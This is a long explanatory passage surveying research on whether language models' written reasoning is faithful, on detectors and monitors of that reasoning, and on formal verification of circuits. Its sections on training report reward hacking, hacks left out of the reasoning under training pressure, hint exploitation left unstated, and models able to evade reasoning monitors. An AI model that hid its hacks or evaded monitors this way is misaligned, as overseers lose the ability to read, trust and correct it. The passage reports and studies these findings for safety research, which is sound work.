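Researchers usually ask whether written reasoning is "faithful", but the word covers several questions that need different tests.

- The reasoning is *valid* if its statements are true and each step follows from the ones before. A reader can check this from the text alone.
- A step is *used* if the answer depends on its content. To find out, someone has to change the step and see what happens to the answer.
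- The reasoning is *complete* if it mentions everything that substantially affected the answer. This is the hardest to establish, because the tester has to consider influences that the text doesn't mention.

Haiku described carrying the one, which is valid arithmetic, but didn't add that way. It may well have used its invalid claim that the cosine is 0.8. If a tester had changed 0.8 to 0.6 in the text, Haiku might have multiplied by 5 and answered 3. That would show that the step affects the answer, but the tester could still miss the main problem, that the 0.8 came from the user's suggestion.

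### Swapping a written step inside the model

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested whether models use their written steps. They call a step load-bearing if changing the model's internal representation of it changes the final answer in a predictable way.

Their prompts contain facts about invented words, so the model can't have memorised the answers. A made-up prompt of this kind might include:

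- The mentor of Dax is Grunkum.
- The rival of Grunkum is Pell.
- The rival of Trosk is Vimmy.

The researchers ask the model to name the rival of Dax's mentor. The model has to write each step, so it writes "Grunkum" and then answers "Pell". In a second prompt, Dax's mentor is Trosk, and the model writes "Trosk" and then answers "Vimmy".

They save the activations at the position where the model wrote "Trosk", rerun the original prompt, and insert the saved activations where the model wrote "Grunkum". The text still reads "Grunkum", but from the patched layer upwards the model's state at that position is the one for "Trosk". If the model uses the step, it should answer "Vimmy". If it had already computed the answer another way, it should still answer "Pell". They count any other answer as disruption.

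This prediction makes the test stricter than earlier ones that only measured how much a patch damaged performance.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane tested two small Qwen models on questions with two to six steps, or hops, using only runs in which the model had answered correctly. They also ran a text-editing test on the same questions, in which they replaced "Grunkum" with "Trosk" in the written reasoning, deleted everything after that word and let the model continue.

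| Share of cases that switched to the predicted answer | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the written step | 76.9% | 54.8% |
| Patching, two-hop questions | 75–79% at every length | 68.4% |
| Patching, six-hop questions | 75–79% at every length | 29.7% |
| Editing the text | 88.2% | 67.6% |

The controls for Qwen3-4B support the result. Inserting the same activations at a random position gave the predicted answer only 11.3% of the time, and patching after the model had answered had no effect. Patching the original fact in the prompt, which the researchers treat as the upper limit for any patch, worked 83% of the time. By these figures, patching the written step had about 93% of the maximum effect, but the paper reports 96%.

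### Why editing the text gives a higher score

On matched cases in Qwen3-4B, 111 switched to the predicted answer only when the researchers edited the text, and 14 switched only when they patched the activations. With 851 cases, the difference is

$$\frac{111 - 14}{851} = 11.4\%$$

The gap was widest on two-hop questions, at 20.2 points, and narrowed to 6.6 points on six-hop questions. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much models rely on their written steps, especially on easy questions. They argue that the model may simply be rereading a transcript that the edit has made inconsistent.

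But a model would use a written step by rereading its own text. A more ordinary explanation for the gap is also that editing a word changes the model's state at that position in every layer, whereas the main patching results come from a patch at layer 8, so later positions can still read "Grunkum" from the layers below. Patching at layer 4 leaves fewer such layers and worked slightly more often, in 78.3% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane acknowledge that patching very early comes close to replacing the word itself. It seems safest to treat the text-editing score as an upper bound, as they recommend, and the patching score as something like a lower bound.

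The smaller model's decline is also hard to interpret. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane think its written steps become mere narration as questions get longer. However, its text-editing score was only 9 to 19 points above its patching score at every length, so the text-editing score must have fallen below 50% on six-hop questions. A weak model might read the new step correctly and then make a mistake on one of the remaining hops, which would lower its score even though it had used the step.

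The test is still a good example to follow because it specifies the expected answer in advance. Its main limitation is its task, in which the prompt requires the model to write every step and each step is a single name the model can look up. Steps in a legal argument or a program are harder to swap, and it's less clear what answer each swap should produce.

### Easy questions and hard ones

On familiar problems, models often ignore mistakes in their own reasoning. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers, corrupted one step, cut off the rest and had the model continue. Some edits changed a number or an arithmetic operation. Others confidently asserted a wrong answer or reversed a conclusion. These are the results for Google's Gemma-2-9B:

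| Questions | Accuracy before any change | Corrupted step led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The model depends more on what it has already written when a problem is hard, since it can presumably work out the answer to an easy one again from the question.

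The comparison between datasets isn't quite fair, because only the maths problems had changes to numbers in this experiment. Jia and Mu therefore ran the missing combinations. Errors in words led to wrong answers in 6.5% of cases on the school maths problems, while errors in numbers did so in 64.5% of cases on a harder arithmetic task. Results also varied within the knowledge questions, which all have the same format, from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for the subject "global facts".

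In their statistical model, task difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of error for only 0.8%. The type of error seems to matter more than this in some cases. On the harder arithmetic task, errors in words led to wrong answers at most 24.2% of the time, far less often than errors in numbers. Difficulty still looks like the larger influence overall, but testing only one kind of edit could give a misleading result.

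A correct answer after a corrupted step also has two explanations. The model may have ignored the step, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. Jia and Mu used a language model to tell these cases apart, but the share of error-avoiding responses it classed as ignoring the step ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of its instructions. By contrast, two human annotators agreed in every case on whether the model had followed the error to a wrong answer. The test is therefore much better at showing that a model followed a bad step than at showing that it ignored one.

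This is especially important for models trained to reason at length. In Jia and Mu's tests, a small DeepSeek reasoning model carried errors forward less often than the other models. Someone who looked only at its final answers might conclude that its written reasoning didn't affect them, when the model may have been checking its work.

Jia and Mu see a dilemma for anyone who monitors models by reading their reasoning. On easy tasks the text has little effect on the answer, and on hard tasks errors reach the answer before a monitor can intervene. The claim about hard tasks is less convincing. If an answer depends on a written step, a monitor that reads the step as it appears has a chance to stop the model before it acts, so reading the reasoning may help most on hard tasks.

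### Sharing concepts with the answer

Researchers can also leave the written reasoning unchanged and compare the model's internal states when it answers directly and when it answers after reasoning. If the same concepts are active both times, the reasoning might seem to reflect how the model normally reaches the answer.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tested this idea on five models and four sets of questions. They used a sparse autoencoder to list the features active at the point of answering, with and without reasoning. Suppose 50 features are active for the direct answer and 60 after reasoning, with 40 in common. The lists contain 70 different features, so the overlap is 40/70, or 57%. To find out whether the shared features matter, the researchers removed them from the direct run and measured the drop in the answer's probability:

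$$\Delta p = P(\text{answer}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{shared features removed})$$

Removing the shared features usually lowered the probability far more than removing the same number of other active features. However, how similar the two runs were barely predicted the size of the drop. Among cases with above-median similarity, about 54% also had an above-median drop, compared with the 50% expected if there were no relationship. Wang and colleagues conclude that similarity identifies which concepts the two runs share, but that an intervention is needed to measure how much those concepts contribute.

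Removing the shared features from the run with reasoning caused a similarly large drop. But a large drop doesn't show that the model used the written argument, because some shared features may be generic. In a multiple-choice test, where both answers are letters, a feature for "answer with a letter" could be active in both runs and strongly affect the result even though it is unrelated to the argument.

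The study also found that some shared concepts with a large effect on the answer didn't appear in the written reasoning. Reasoning that omits such concepts is incomplete, even if every step in it is valid and the model used every step.

### Looking for signs of unfaithful reasoning

Testing every step by intervention is slow, so a detector that flags suspicious reasoning would be useful. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called VERITAS, which applies the Jacobian lens throughout a chain of reasoning.

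VERITAS starts with pairs of reasoning chains for the same question, one labelled faithful and the other unfaithful. It divides each chain into stages and averages the activations at each layer and stage, separately for faithful and unfaithful chains. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and the lens finds the vocabulary words whose vectors are closest to it. VERITAS then measures how strongly a new chain's activations match these words, and how the match changes across layers and stages. A simple classifier uses these measurements to label the chain. In faithful chains, words related to the question's context remained prominent, and words related to checking became more prominent towards the end. In unfaithful chains, the context words faded early and gave way to words about explaining and reporting.

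Averaged over five datasets, VERITAS had a balanced accuracy of 0.749 on a Qwen model and 0.737 on a Llama model, where guessing would give 0.5. The best competing methods reached 0.655 and 0.644. The advantage varied by dataset. On the dataset where VERITAS did best with Qwen, it scored 0.852, compared with 0.819 for an ordinary probe on the last token of the reasoning.

An accuracy of about 0.75 is too low to establish whether a particular chain is faithful. Suppose 100 of 1,000 chains are unfaithful, and the detector is right about 75% of each kind. It would catch 75 unfaithful chains but also flag 225 faithful ones, so only a quarter of its warnings would be correct. The detector could still help a researcher choose which chains to test by intervention.

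A detector also learns any flaws in its labels. In Jia and Mu's study, a probe seemed to predict with 99.9% accuracy whether a model would ignore an error, correct it or follow it. When they relabelled the data using a language model's judgements instead of a keyword rule, the same kind of probe reached only 75.0%. Most of the lost accuracy came from a link between the keyword labels and the type of edit. A useful check for VERITAS would be to compare faithful and unfaithful chains that reach the same answer, so that the detector can't succeed just by recognising wrong answers.

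### What training does to the evidence

Training can change how much a model's reasoning reveals. In reinforcement learning, a grader rewards good outputs, and a model may learn to exploit flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. The exploit often appears in the model's written reasoning, so developers may be tempted to penalise reasoning that mentions it.

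Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes figures on what happens when training acts on the written reasoning, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Google analysed an existing small training run that had put direct pressure on the reasoning and was not part of any production model.

During this run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. Someone who read only the reasoning would have wrongly thought that the problem was shrinking. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

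If the number of signs of hacking is proportional to the number of hacks, 100 hacks at the start would become 126 by the end. The number that the model didn't mention would rise from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would fall only from about 89 to 80. On that assumption, most of the 61% drop in suspicious words must come from the model using fewer of them per hack, rather than from it not mentioning hacks at all. A monitor that looks for any mention of a hack might therefore lose less effectiveness than one that counts suspicious words.

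In a comparable run where the grading no longer included the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning, rather than training in general, caused the decline, although it is only one comparison. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training directly against its reasoning monitors for this reason and urges other companies to do the same.

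Developers can also train on the reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. Exposure alone doesn't show that the models learned to hide anything, since that depends on what the reward function penalised. But outsiders can't tell from a model's reasoning whether this has happened, so anyone relying on it as evidence should find out how the developer trained the model.

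Training can also make written reasoning more informative. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained models to acknowledge when they had been influenced by a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for wrong answers that matched similar hints. Afterwards, 6% of responses exploited a hint without saying so, compared with 88% for models not trained to acknowledge hints.

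This makes the written reasoning more complete, at least for hints like these. It doesn't show that the reasoning will include other influences, such as an instruction buried in a long document. A model trained to disclose hints might also list ones that had no effect on its answer, so testers would still need to remove the hint and see whether the answer changes.

### Newer models write less down

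Even without such pressure, reasoning becomes less informative if a model no longer needs to write it down. Lindsey reported this trend for Claude Mythos 5.2 in a December 2026 update, which also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well someone can detect a behaviour, such as cheating on a test, by reading what the model writes. Reasoning can be monitorable without being complete, since a monitor doesn't need to know every step.

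A model can be harder to monitor without deceiving anyone. Xataka's *Lo más inquietante de GPT-6 Astra y Claude Fable 5.1* notes that OpenAI claims Astra has more control over what it reveals, not that it systematically hides its reasoning. In November, Inc. Russia described a study in which OpenAI researchers compared models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The researchers attributed the decline in monitorability partly to greater ability, and also to the models' design, their training and efforts to save computation. In some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

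OpenAI had earlier found that a fairly small model that writes long reasoning can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computation, so a company that answers millions of requests has a reason to prefer the stronger one.

According to Mowshowitz's account of Google's report, Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning is readable by default. The model can often evade a monitor when it has a reason to, but evading it lowers the model's performance on hard tasks. This fits Jia and Mu's finding that written steps matter more on hard problems, since a model that needs the text to reach an answer can't freely change what it writes. This limit on evasion will weaken if models learn to solve harder problems internally.

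Developers may also notice a change late. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet.

An easy first check is to have the model answer the same questions without writing any reasoning. If its accuracy hardly changes, it can reach the answers without the written reasoning, so a correct answer after a valid argument is weak evidence that it used the argument. A large drop in accuracy means the model needs to write something, but the tester still has to change individual steps to find out which ones the answer depends on.

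## What can be proved about a circuit

Most tests of circuits, including the faithfulness scores, use a sample of inputs, so a circuit that passes might still fail on other inputs. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, found such a failure in a model about the size of GPT-2 Small. The task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. A circuit with 17 connections, selected using 768 prompts, was right on 511 of 512 new ones. The one failure proves that the circuit doesn't always work, although most researchers would be happy with 99.8% accuracy.

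If the possible inputs are few enough, someone can prove that a circuit always works by running it on all of them. If the set of inputs is very large or infinite, such as every image that differs slightly from a given one, a proof has to cover many inputs in a single calculation.

### Interval bounds

The field of neural network verification develops such proofs. Its simplest method runs the network on ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a neuron computes $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$. It applies a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged, to the difference $x_1 - x_2$. If $x_1$ lies in [1, 1.2] and $x_2$ in [0.4, 0.5], the smallest possible difference is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the largest is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. These two subtractions prove that the ReLU is active, meaning its input is positive, for all of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges.

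In general, if a neuron has weights $w_i$ and its inputs lie between $l_i$ and $u_i$, the lower bound on their weighted sum is

$$\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i\, l_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i\, u_i$$

and exchanging $l_i$ and $u_i$ gives the upper bound.

These bounds get looser from layer to layer. Suppose a second neuron computes $x_1 + x_2$, which lies in [1.4, 1.7]. In every later layer of this made-up network, the first neuron takes the second value minus the first, and the second neuron adds the two. The results for the first neuron are:

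| Layer | What it computes | True range | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_1 - x_2$ | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| 2 | $2x_2$ | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| 3 | $2(x_1 - x_2)$ | 1.0 to 1.6 | 0.7 to 1.9 |
| 4 | $4x_2$ | 1.6 to 2.0 | 0.6 to 3.0 |
| 5 | $4(x_1 - x_2)$ | 2.0 to 3.2 | 0.2 to 5.0 |
| 6 | $8x_2$ | 3.2 to 4.0 | −1.2 to 8.4 |

By layer 6 the interval includes negative numbers, so the method can no longer prove that the neuron is active, although it always is. The method treats a neuron's inputs as if they varied independently. In layer 2 it combines the smallest sum, which requires $x_1 = 1$, with the largest difference, which requires $x_1 = 1.2$.

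A failed proof does not show that a claim about a circuit is false. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) warn in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* that loose bounds on transformers often cause false alarms.

Better verifiers track how values depend on the input. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won this year's competition. It bounds each neuron by linear functions of earlier values, so shared terms can cancel, which they didn't in the table. If the bounds don't show whether a ReLU is active, α,β-CROWN splits the problem into two cases and bounds each one separately, so the number of cases can double with every undecided ReLU.

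### Circuits with a guarantee

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used α,β-CROWN to search for circuits in four small image networks. Their first guarantee covers a region of inputs. Let $f_G(z)$ be the full network's output on image $z$, and let $f_C(z \mid \alpha)$ be the circuit's output when everything outside the circuit has the fixed values $\alpha$. The circuit must satisfy

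$$\left| f_C(z \mid \alpha) - f_G(z) \right| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in the region.}$$

The region contains every image whose pixels are all within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the corresponding pixels in one of three given images. Verifiers normally work on one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues joined the network and the circuit into a single larger network with a shared input. The verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than $\delta$ in this region.

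Another guarantee covers a range of patched values. The circuit's input stays fixed, while the values outside the circuit can be any that an image in a given region could produce. This avoids an arbitrary choice between zero and mean ablation.

The search starts with the whole network and considers each component in turn, removing it if the guarantee still holds without it. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues ran the same search but checked only the three original images. The table gives the results for the input guarantee:

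| Task | Components in the network | Average size, sampled | Sampled circuits that met the guarantee | Average size, proved | Time for the proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering an aircraft on the ground | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
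| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

Every proved circuit meets the guarantee because the search rejects any that don't. The proved circuits are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, but the sampled search took less than half a second.

The low pass rates for sampled circuits partly reflect a weak baseline. A search that also tried altered images, especially ones chosen to make the circuit fail, would probably have done better. The pass rates also depend on the criterion. For digits, the circuit's score for the correct class had to stay within 2 of the network's. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the circuit to keep half of the correct class's lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits passed.

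Larger regions need larger circuits. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the proved circuits for digits contained about half of the network's 31 neurons. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, they contained 28.8 on average, which is nearly the whole network, so they explain very little.

Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation met the patching guarantee, depending on the network. Finding a circuit with a proved guarantee took up to 90 minutes.

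### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Researchers usually want the smallest circuit that works, but "smallest" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that takes two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and combines six components by XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of them output 1. Component $v_1$ computes $x_2$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ both compute $x_1$, $v_4$ and $v_5$ both compute $x_1$ XOR $x_2$, and $v_6$ is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs $x_2$.

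| Kind of minimality | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the components breaks the circuit | $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5, v_6$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | $v_1$ |

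A search that starts with all six components and removes one at a time gets stuck after removing $v_6$. Removing $v_2$ alone breaks the circuit because nothing then cancels $v_3$, although removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together would work.

This can't happen if the criterion is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. Hadad and colleagues prove that the one-at-a-time search then always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. They also show that the criterion is monotonic if it requires the input and patching guarantees together and the patching region includes the input region. While a component is outside the circuit, the guarantee covers every value it could take. Once added, it takes its actual value, which the guarantee already covered, so the guarantee still holds.

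The argument also requires the guarantee to cover every combination of activations from different inputs. Real activations may not satisfy this condition. In Grant and colleagues' example of patching, two points inside a disc combined to give one outside it. A verifier can include such combinations, but it must then rule out failures that the model would never produce.

Monotonicity also helps to find the smallest circuit. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal from the full network breaks the criterion. Every working circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set. The size of the smallest collection that includes a member of each blocking set found so far is therefore a lower bound on circuit size. In some runs on handwritten digits, the circuit from the ordinary search matched this bound, so it was provably as small as possible, though another circuit of the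 same size could also work.

### How far this is from a language model

The digit network has 10,479 parameters, and Gemma 2-2B has roughly 200,000 times as many. Size isn't the only obstacle. The competition that Ladner and colleagues describe includes questions about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of them allow only a single pixel to change. The competition's transformer benchmark uses image models that have two or three layers and a simpler operation in place of the usual rescaling.

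Transformers are hard to verify because attention multiplies queries by keys, and both vary with the input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gets tighter bounds by using facts about attention that plain intervals leave out. Suppose the attention weight on one word lies between 0.5 and 0.7, on a second between 0.2 and 0.5, and on a third between 0.1 and 0.3. Going by the intervals alone, the first two could tie at 0.5. But the three weights must sum to one, so the second can be at most 0.4, and the first word always gets the most attention.

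They applied the method to two attention heads in GPT-2 Small that earlier work had identified as detectors of repeated words. They tried to prove that each head would keep attending most to the same word if every number in the input vectors could change by up to 0.0005. The proof succeeded on all 60 prompts for one head and on only one prompt for the other. Looking at attention on ordinary prompts wouldn't have revealed this difference.

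Even changes of 0.001–0.002 are only 3–7% of the change needed to replace a token with its nearest neighbour, so the region around a prompt contains no other text that a user could type. For deeper layers, the method also relies on a sampled estimate of its own error, multiplied by a safety factor, so those results aren't strict proofs. The largest model Zhang and colleagues tried was GPT-2 Medium, with 355 million parameters. They certified 41% of cases on it, and each sample took about 45 minutes.

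Somani instead rebuilt the model to make a proof possible, partly by removing the rescaling steps and replacing an attention head with a short program. The resulting circuit for closing quotations has three connections. Somani verified in exact arithmetic that it chooses the correct quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. The proof also covers small changes to the last residual-stream vector, whose effect is easy to bound because the final step is linear. For example, if the output vectors for the two quotation marks differ by (0.5, −1, 0.5), changing each coordinate of the residual-stream vector by at most 0.01 can reduce the correct mark's lead by at most 0.01 × (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.02.

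Somani states that the theorem is about the rebuilt model. Even in that model, removing two program heads that Somani had installed, including the one in the circuit, left 1,256 of the 1,280 answers correct, because the model has another route to the answer. So a proof that a circuit is correct doesn't show that the model depends on it. A task with brackets, which needs almost the same procedure, was much harder. The only circuit that got every new prompt right kept all 144 of the original model's attention heads.

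A guarantee can also apply to the search for a circuit. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run an ordinary search on many random samples of the example set and keep only the components that appear consistently. Suppose each sample leaves out 90% of the examples, and a component appears in more than 90% of the resulting circuits. If someone changes four examples, about 66% of samples ($0.9^4$) contain none of them, and the search gives the same result on those samples. The changes can affect only the other 34%, so the component still appears in more than half of the circuits. Anani and colleagues estimate these shares from a finite number of runs, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. They tested the method on GPT-2 Small, among other models. The method rules out circuits that depend on a few examples, but a stable circuit can still be a wrong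 account of the model.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) suggests a way to measure how well someone understands a model. Good understanding should make it possible to prove that the model performs well without running it on every input.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* studies 151 one-layer transformers trained to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a model on all $64^4$ inputs, about 16.8 million, proves its exact accuracy and takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. The average accuracy across the models was 99.92%.

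The models attend much more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to, so the output is a weighted mix of what the head copies. Gross and colleagues use this to prove that a model must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other value. Checking these takes about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

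Proofs that are shorter still use more of the explanation and guarantee less. With about $2^{21}$ operations, the best average guarantee was about 70%. A proof can calculate the effect of whatever the explanation leaves out, which takes longer, or assume that it does as much damage as possible, which weakens the guarantee. Under the worst-case assumption, small errors can add up to a useless result. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error.

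A proof of this kind can also test an explanation. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) require their proof-checking program to give a valid guarantee for any explanation, so a bad explanation can only weaken the guarantee. They studied small networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Other researchers had published two conflicting explanations of how networks do this task, and neither gave a useful guarantee. Their own explanation combines parts of both. The proof based on it ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. For the rest, the explanation may be incomplete or the proof too crude.

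*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the approach to models with MLP layers, with the goal of bounding an MLP's behaviour without running it on every input. The largest model so far is in *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which studies a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. Earlier proofs required someone to work out the argument by hand for each model. This paper derives one from a crosscoder, a relative of the transcoder that describes many layers with a single set of features. If $\varepsilon_{\ell}$ is the error after layer $\ell$, then

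$$\varepsilon_{\ell} \le K_{\ell}\, \varepsilon_{\ell-1} + e_{\ell}$$

where $K_\ell$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference, and $e_\ell$ is the new error from describing that layer with features. If every layer adds 0.1 and can magnify differences tenfold, the bound grows from 0.1 to 1.1, 11.1 and 111.1 over four layers. The paper gets meaningful bounds within single MLP layers but none for the whole model.

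One way to avoid these worst cases is to settle for an estimate. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a way to estimate a network's average output from its weights, but only for networks with random weights. Doing this for trained networks is an open problem.

### What the theorem doesn't cover

A theorem about a circuit applies only to the inputs specified in its statement. Somani's solver found that the verified circuit fails on an input outside the 1,280 prompts covered by the proof. For a company that wants to know whether its assistant follows a refund policy, the relevant inputs are all the messages customers might type, and nobody knows how to specify that set.

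The formal statement may also differ from the rule people have in mind. Somani's theorem compares only the scores of the two quotation marks, so it would still hold if the circuit scored some other word higher than both. In Hadad and colleagues' main test, the circuit's score for the right digit could differ from the network's by up to 2, which may be enough to change the answer. "Every closing bracket matches an earlier opening one" is easy to formalise, but "Reply only in French" is much harder. A rule that every word must appear in a French dictionary would accept the English phrase "dire pain", because *dire* and *pain* are also French words, meaning "say" and "bread".

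A proof about a circuit doesn't cover the labels that people give to its components. A verifier works with numbers and connections, so the theorem stays the same if someone renames the "Texas" feature "Oklahoma". Compact proofs offer some protection against wrong explanations, since an explanation that doesn't fit the weights usually gives a poor bound on accuracy. But several explanations might support the same bound. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) likewise notes that neither compact proofs nor verified circuit discovery identifies a unique true circuit.

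### Checking a proof that a model wrote

Proving that an output is correct is often much easier than proving how the model produced it. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) guards against made-up proofs by using Lean, a proof assistant whose core program, the kernel, checks each mathematical proof step by step. A human expert then confirms that the formal theorem means the same as the claim in ordinary language, which Lean can't do.

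Lean accepts a valid proof whether the model reasoned its way to it, found it after a thousand failed attempts or remembered it from its training data. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore how the model found the proof. Checking also takes no more work for a larger model, because it depends on the proof and not on the model's weights. Interval bounds, however, have to be computed through every layer of the model.

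A certificate for one proof doesn't show that the model's next proof will be valid. Checking an output also can't show how the model arrived at it, such as whether it refused a request because of a safety rule or because it misunderstood the user.
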